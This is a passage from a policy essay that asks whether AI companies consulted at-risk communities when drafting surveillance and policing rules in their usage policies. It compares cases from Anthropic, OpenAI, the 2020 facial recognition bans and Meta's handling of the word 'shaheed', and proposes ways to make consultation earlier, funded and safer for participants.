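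The largest of these exercises was an opinion survey. Anthropic (2026) questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, deliberately including people who don't use AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, while 43% trusted independent experts. Surveillance was among the more common fears. Anthropic concluded that the companies building AI should not set its direction alone. But the survey asked about AI in general, not about whether the ban on tracking should have an exception for missing adults. Anthropic did not cite the survey among its reasons for revising its usage policy in October 2026.

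Anthropic could do more for small groups with a survey this large by publishing their results separately and asking them about particular clauses. A community that makes up 1% of the population would supply about 520 respondents, enough to estimate its views to within roughly four percentage points. The survey would still miss many of the people with most to fear, since an undocumented migrant, for example, is unlikely to join an online panel and disclose their status.

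### Asking staff and advisers

OpenAI says it held "listening sessions across the company" when writing its principles for national security and police customers, and involved employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. The outside expert was David Kris, who helped run the process and gave an independent view. Kris led the US Justice Department's National Security Division from 2009 to 2011 and is an authority on surveillance law.

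Someone with that background can tell a company how an agency's lawyers will read the word "unauthorized". The employees also have a stake. Some may be migrants or come from heavily policed neighbourhoods, but OpenAI consulted them as employees. OpenAI does not name any group that its government customers might monitor.

The principles became part of the usage policy in November 2026. OpenAI's four-point summary of that update included the new approval requirement for police uses but didn't mention any consultation. Its one promise of future engagement dates from August 2026, when it said it would engage civil society and technical experts as it develops tools for the bodies that oversee intelligence agencies. That could give outside groups some influence over the tools, but the promise doesn't cover the rules on what agencies may do.

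In August 2025 Anthropic also set up an 11-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, which included a former US senator and people from the intelligence community. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted this as a way to secure the company's place in a lucrative market. That may be too cynical, since former officials also know how agencies get around their own rules. The members' experience is mostly in running and overseeing agencies. The council is unlikely to have shaped Anthropic's new wording on police use, which the company announced 12 days before it unveiled the council.

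The nearest thing to consultation at Anthropic is a review of how its models handle free expression. In April 2026 Anthropic named three outside organisations working on it: the Collective Intelligence Project, the Foundation for American Innovation, and The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Experts on censorship could reasonably speak for dissidents who can't safely speak for themselves, the fallback Principle 18 allows. But the review concerns the models' behaviour. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any results, and it hasn't said whether the three organisations talked to any dissidents.

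### Pressure from outside

People at risk and their allies have had more success when they acted without being consulted. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. It was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. That summer the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face-matching service, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Civil rights groups had already asked Amazon to stop selling the service to governments, but Amazon had disputed the criticism and kept selling it.

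After police killed George Floyd in May 2020, three companies restricted or stopped their sales of facial recognition. IBM left the general facial recognition business on 8 June. Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its service on 10 June, and later extended it indefinitely. Microsoft announced its ban on sales to American police departments on 11 June. That ban is still in Microsoft's code of conduct. It is one of the firmest rules in any provider's policy, and it protects a community that had campaigned for it.

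The companies hadn't consulted that community, however. The research had been public for two years, but the companies made a decision only after nationwide protests. The people harmed had to wait until ignoring them would hurt the companies. Pressure also tends to produce rules about whatever is in the news, which may be why Microsoft's ban leaves out federal agencies.

Employees can apply pressure more quickly. Google's staff helped end the company's work on the Pentagon's drone footage project in 2018 and bring about the AI principles it kept until 2025. When the Pentagon turned against Anthropic in early 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to hold out against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. They argued that the government was exploiting each company's fear "that the other will give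 in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

OpenAI added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance to its Pentagon contract on 2 March, which was part of what the signatories wanted. Customers and journalists were also criticising the deal, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed. In April, more than 560 Google employees wrote to urge their company to refuse classified military work. That letter seems to have achieved less, since JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* still listed Google among the Pentagon's military AI contractors in June.

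Amnesty International (2026) wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 May 2026 to ask about the human rights risks of military uses of their models. OpenAI replied a week later, and Anthropic had not replied by the time Amnesty published OpenAI's response. OpenAI described its existing rules and its Pentagon agreement and welcomed further dialogue, but announced no change. Amnesty had asked for information and a response, so OpenAI was not refusing a particular demand.

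In June, more than 200 civil society groups and advocates issued a statement that, according to JURIST, called on companies to stop providing AI that helps armies choose targets and to refuse contracts with agencies that violate international law. The signatories pointed to American strikes on Iran, in which AI tools helped hit nearly 2,000 targets in 48 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. They argued that a human who approves targets at that rate is "rubber-stamping" them.

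A few weeks later, OpenAI published its national security principles, which allow help with choosing targets, contrary to the groups' main demand. OpenAI doesn't mention the groups' statement in the principles and may have settled the text before the statement came out.

*Our Tech, Our Future*, a September 2026 essay collection by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, sets out what civil rights advocates want from technology companies. It was produced by the Leadership Conference, an American civil rights coalition. One essay is about immigration enforcement and mass surveillance. In another, Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency against job discrimination, argues that employers should bring workers into decisions about AI at work, partly because workers know which tools would help. Providers that want to consult at-risk communities in the United States could easily find organisations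 to start with.

### Meta and the word "shaheed"

Meta, the social media company, has come much closer to passing the test. People often translate the Arabic word "shaheed" as "martyr", but it has several meanings, and speakers also use it for victims of accidents and crimes. Meta assumed the word was praise and removed posts that applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous people. The company believed that "shaheed" accounted for more removals on its platforms than any other word or phrase.

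Meta began to review the rule in 2020 but couldn't agree internally on a replacement. In 2023 it asked the Oversight Board, the body it had created to review its content decisions, for advice. The Board invited public comments and talked with people from regions where the word is used every day. In March 2024 it published its opinion that the rule restricted speech far too widely, affecting journalists and ordinary Arabic speakers. It recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence, such as an image of a weapon. Meta accepted the main recommendation that July and credited the Board.

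All four conditions seem to hold. People whose posts were at risk could comment before Meta decided, the Board published the comments and its reasoning, the rule became narrower, and Meta explained why. Arnstein would still call this placation, since Meta was free to reject the advice. The process was also slow, taking four years from the first review to the change.

Meta's rule affected Meta's own users, who could see that their posts had disappeared. Someone whom an intelligence agency tracks with an AI model usually has no such sign. But an AI provider could easily adopt other parts of the process by putting a specific question to an independent body, letting it hear from whomever it chose, and promising a public answer to each recommendation. In July 2026, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reported that leading models were less likely to criticise governments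 that restrict free expression. That study tested the models' responses, and the Board has no authority over any AI provider's usage policy.

### No usage policy passes

| Case | Who gave their views | Did the company ask people at risk beforehand? | Is their input on record? | Did the text change as they asked? | Is there a link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Not as a group | Yes | Yes, in a research model and one Claude 3 principle | Yes |
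| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Not as a group | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Anthropic's rule on political content, 2025 | Users | No | Only in Anthropic's summary | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's public survey, 2025 | 51,993 Americans | Not as a group | Yes | No reported change | No |
| Anthropic's advisory council, 2025 | 11 advisers, including former officials | None named | No | Unknown | No |
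| Anthropic's review of expression, 2026 | Three organisations | Unknown | Not yet | No reported change | No |
| OpenAI's national security principles, 2026 | Staff and David Kris | None named | No | Unknown | Only for staff and Kris |
| Police facial recognition, 2020 | Researchers, campaigners and protesters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, by timing |
| Staff letters, 2026 | Google and OpenAI employees | No | Yes | In part, in OpenAI's Pentagon contract | Unclear |
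| Amnesty's letters and the June statement, 2026 | Human rights groups | No | Yes | No | No |
| Meta and "shaheed", 2023–24 | Public commenters and regional groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only case in which consulting people at risk changed a policy concerns a social media rule, not an AI provider's usage policy. The conclusion about AI providers is firmest for OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which names any at-risk group that it consulted about surveillance or policing. It is weaker for other providers because their drafting is less well documented, though Klyman's 2024 finding that developers wrote their policies without outside input supports it.

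In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic credits users' complaints for its looser rule on political content, so it can evidently say who complained and what it did in response. In the same announcement, it promises continuing work with civil society but credits no change to that work.

People at risk may have influenced these policies even though there is no evidence that they did. Anthropic forbids its customers to discriminate by caste, which American federal law does not list as a protected characteristic. It also forbids them to unmask anonymous people in order to harass or surveil them. Dalit activists and exiled journalists might have asked for these rules, but an employee might equally have thought of them without consulting anyone.

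A company's silence about consultation is stronger evidence that none took place if the company would usually have mentioned it. Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that Anthropic did or didn't consult people at risk about its surveillance clause. If a company that had done so would mention it 70% of the time, its silence lowers the probability from 50% to 23%. If participants usually insisted on secrecy, so that the company would mention it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. Both companies have named outside advisers elsewhere, which makes 23% the more plausible figure, but that still leaves a substantial chance that a consultation took place.

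### Objections to consultation

Many researchers who study public participation in AI are suspicious of it. *FAccT-Checked* (2026) and *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) both discuss "participation washing", in which an organisation holds meetings that change nothing and then cites them as support. *The urban right to AI* (2026) attributes much of this to timing, because people who join after an organisation has fixed its goals can't alter the choices that matter most. For example, a provider could sign a contract to supply a border agency with a model and only then invite migrants to discuss how the agency should use it.

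Consultation can leave out the people at risk without obvious bad faith. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a tool that scores families for the risk of child abuse when someone calls its child welfare hotline. The county presented the process as a model of responsible governance. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the official documents and finds that professionals stood in for the families, who appear only as sources of data. People who doubted that the county should score families at all were left out before participation began. A provider could make the same mistake by asking how police should use a model to rank suspects without asking whether they should.

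The remedy is to consult earlier and publish more. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish new rules about a month before they take effect. Releasing the same texts as drafts, with a promise to answer objections, would have required little more than a delay. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that connects each contribution to what the organisation did with it. This would supply the evidence that the second and fourth parts of the test require. Readers could also recognise a token consultation if the ledger listed many suggestions and no changes.

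Customers would also comment on an open draft, and a defence contractor can afford better lawyers than a tenants' association. That is a reason to publish who said what, at least by type of organisation, and to seek out people who wouldn't otherwise respond. Customers already complain in private, so an open process would probably reduce their advantage.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) goes further and recommends paid community bodies with authority over when a high-risk system is ready for use. If contracts guaranteed that authority, it would reach the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder. A full veto is harder to defend, since crime victims also have a stake in what police can do and no single community speaks for everyone affected. A panel might instead have the power to delay an exception for 60 days and require the provider to answer its objections publicly, with the final decision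 left to the provider.

Governments do not have an obviously better record on consultation, though some people would rather leave these decisions to them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia took public comments on AI policy. All three informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but did little to involve them further.

Consultation also takes work. A refugee organisation that reads a draft policy, gathers its members' views and writes a response has less time for refugees, while the company gets a better product for nothing. Providers should pay for this work. Paying 40 people $100 an hour for ten hours each would cost $40,000, a trivial amount for a large AI company. But an organisation that depends on the fee may soften its criticism. A foundation or university could choose the participants and pass on the money, so that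 nobody loses the next invitation by criticising the company.

Spokespeople may be unrepresentative even when they are independent. The head of a national charity may never have had the police at her door. In Allegheny County, though, professionals did know things that the tool's designers didn't. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* cites an analysis in which the algorithm alone produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county opened an investigation, and its workers' judgement cut this to 9%. A provider should therefore talk to professionals, but also to the people affected. The families could have told the county what a mistaken investigation does to a household.

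Being consulted can put some people in physical danger. An Iranian activist who advises an American company on surveillance may put relatives in Tehran at risk, and a list of participants would help the agency looking for them. The need to protect participants conflicts with the demand for a public record. Under Principle 21 of the UN principles, what a company publishes shouldn't endanger the people affected.

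The record can usually leave names out. A trusted organisation could interview exiles, remove details that might identify them, and give the provider only a summary, which it could publish after a delay. The provider shouldn't hold the names, because a government could order it to hand them over, as Chinese officials did with Yahoo. Readers would have to trust the organisation to report the interviews honestly, but a second organisation could check a sample. Where this is still too dangerous, human rights defenders outside the country can speak in the exiles' place, and the provider should say that it asked them instead.
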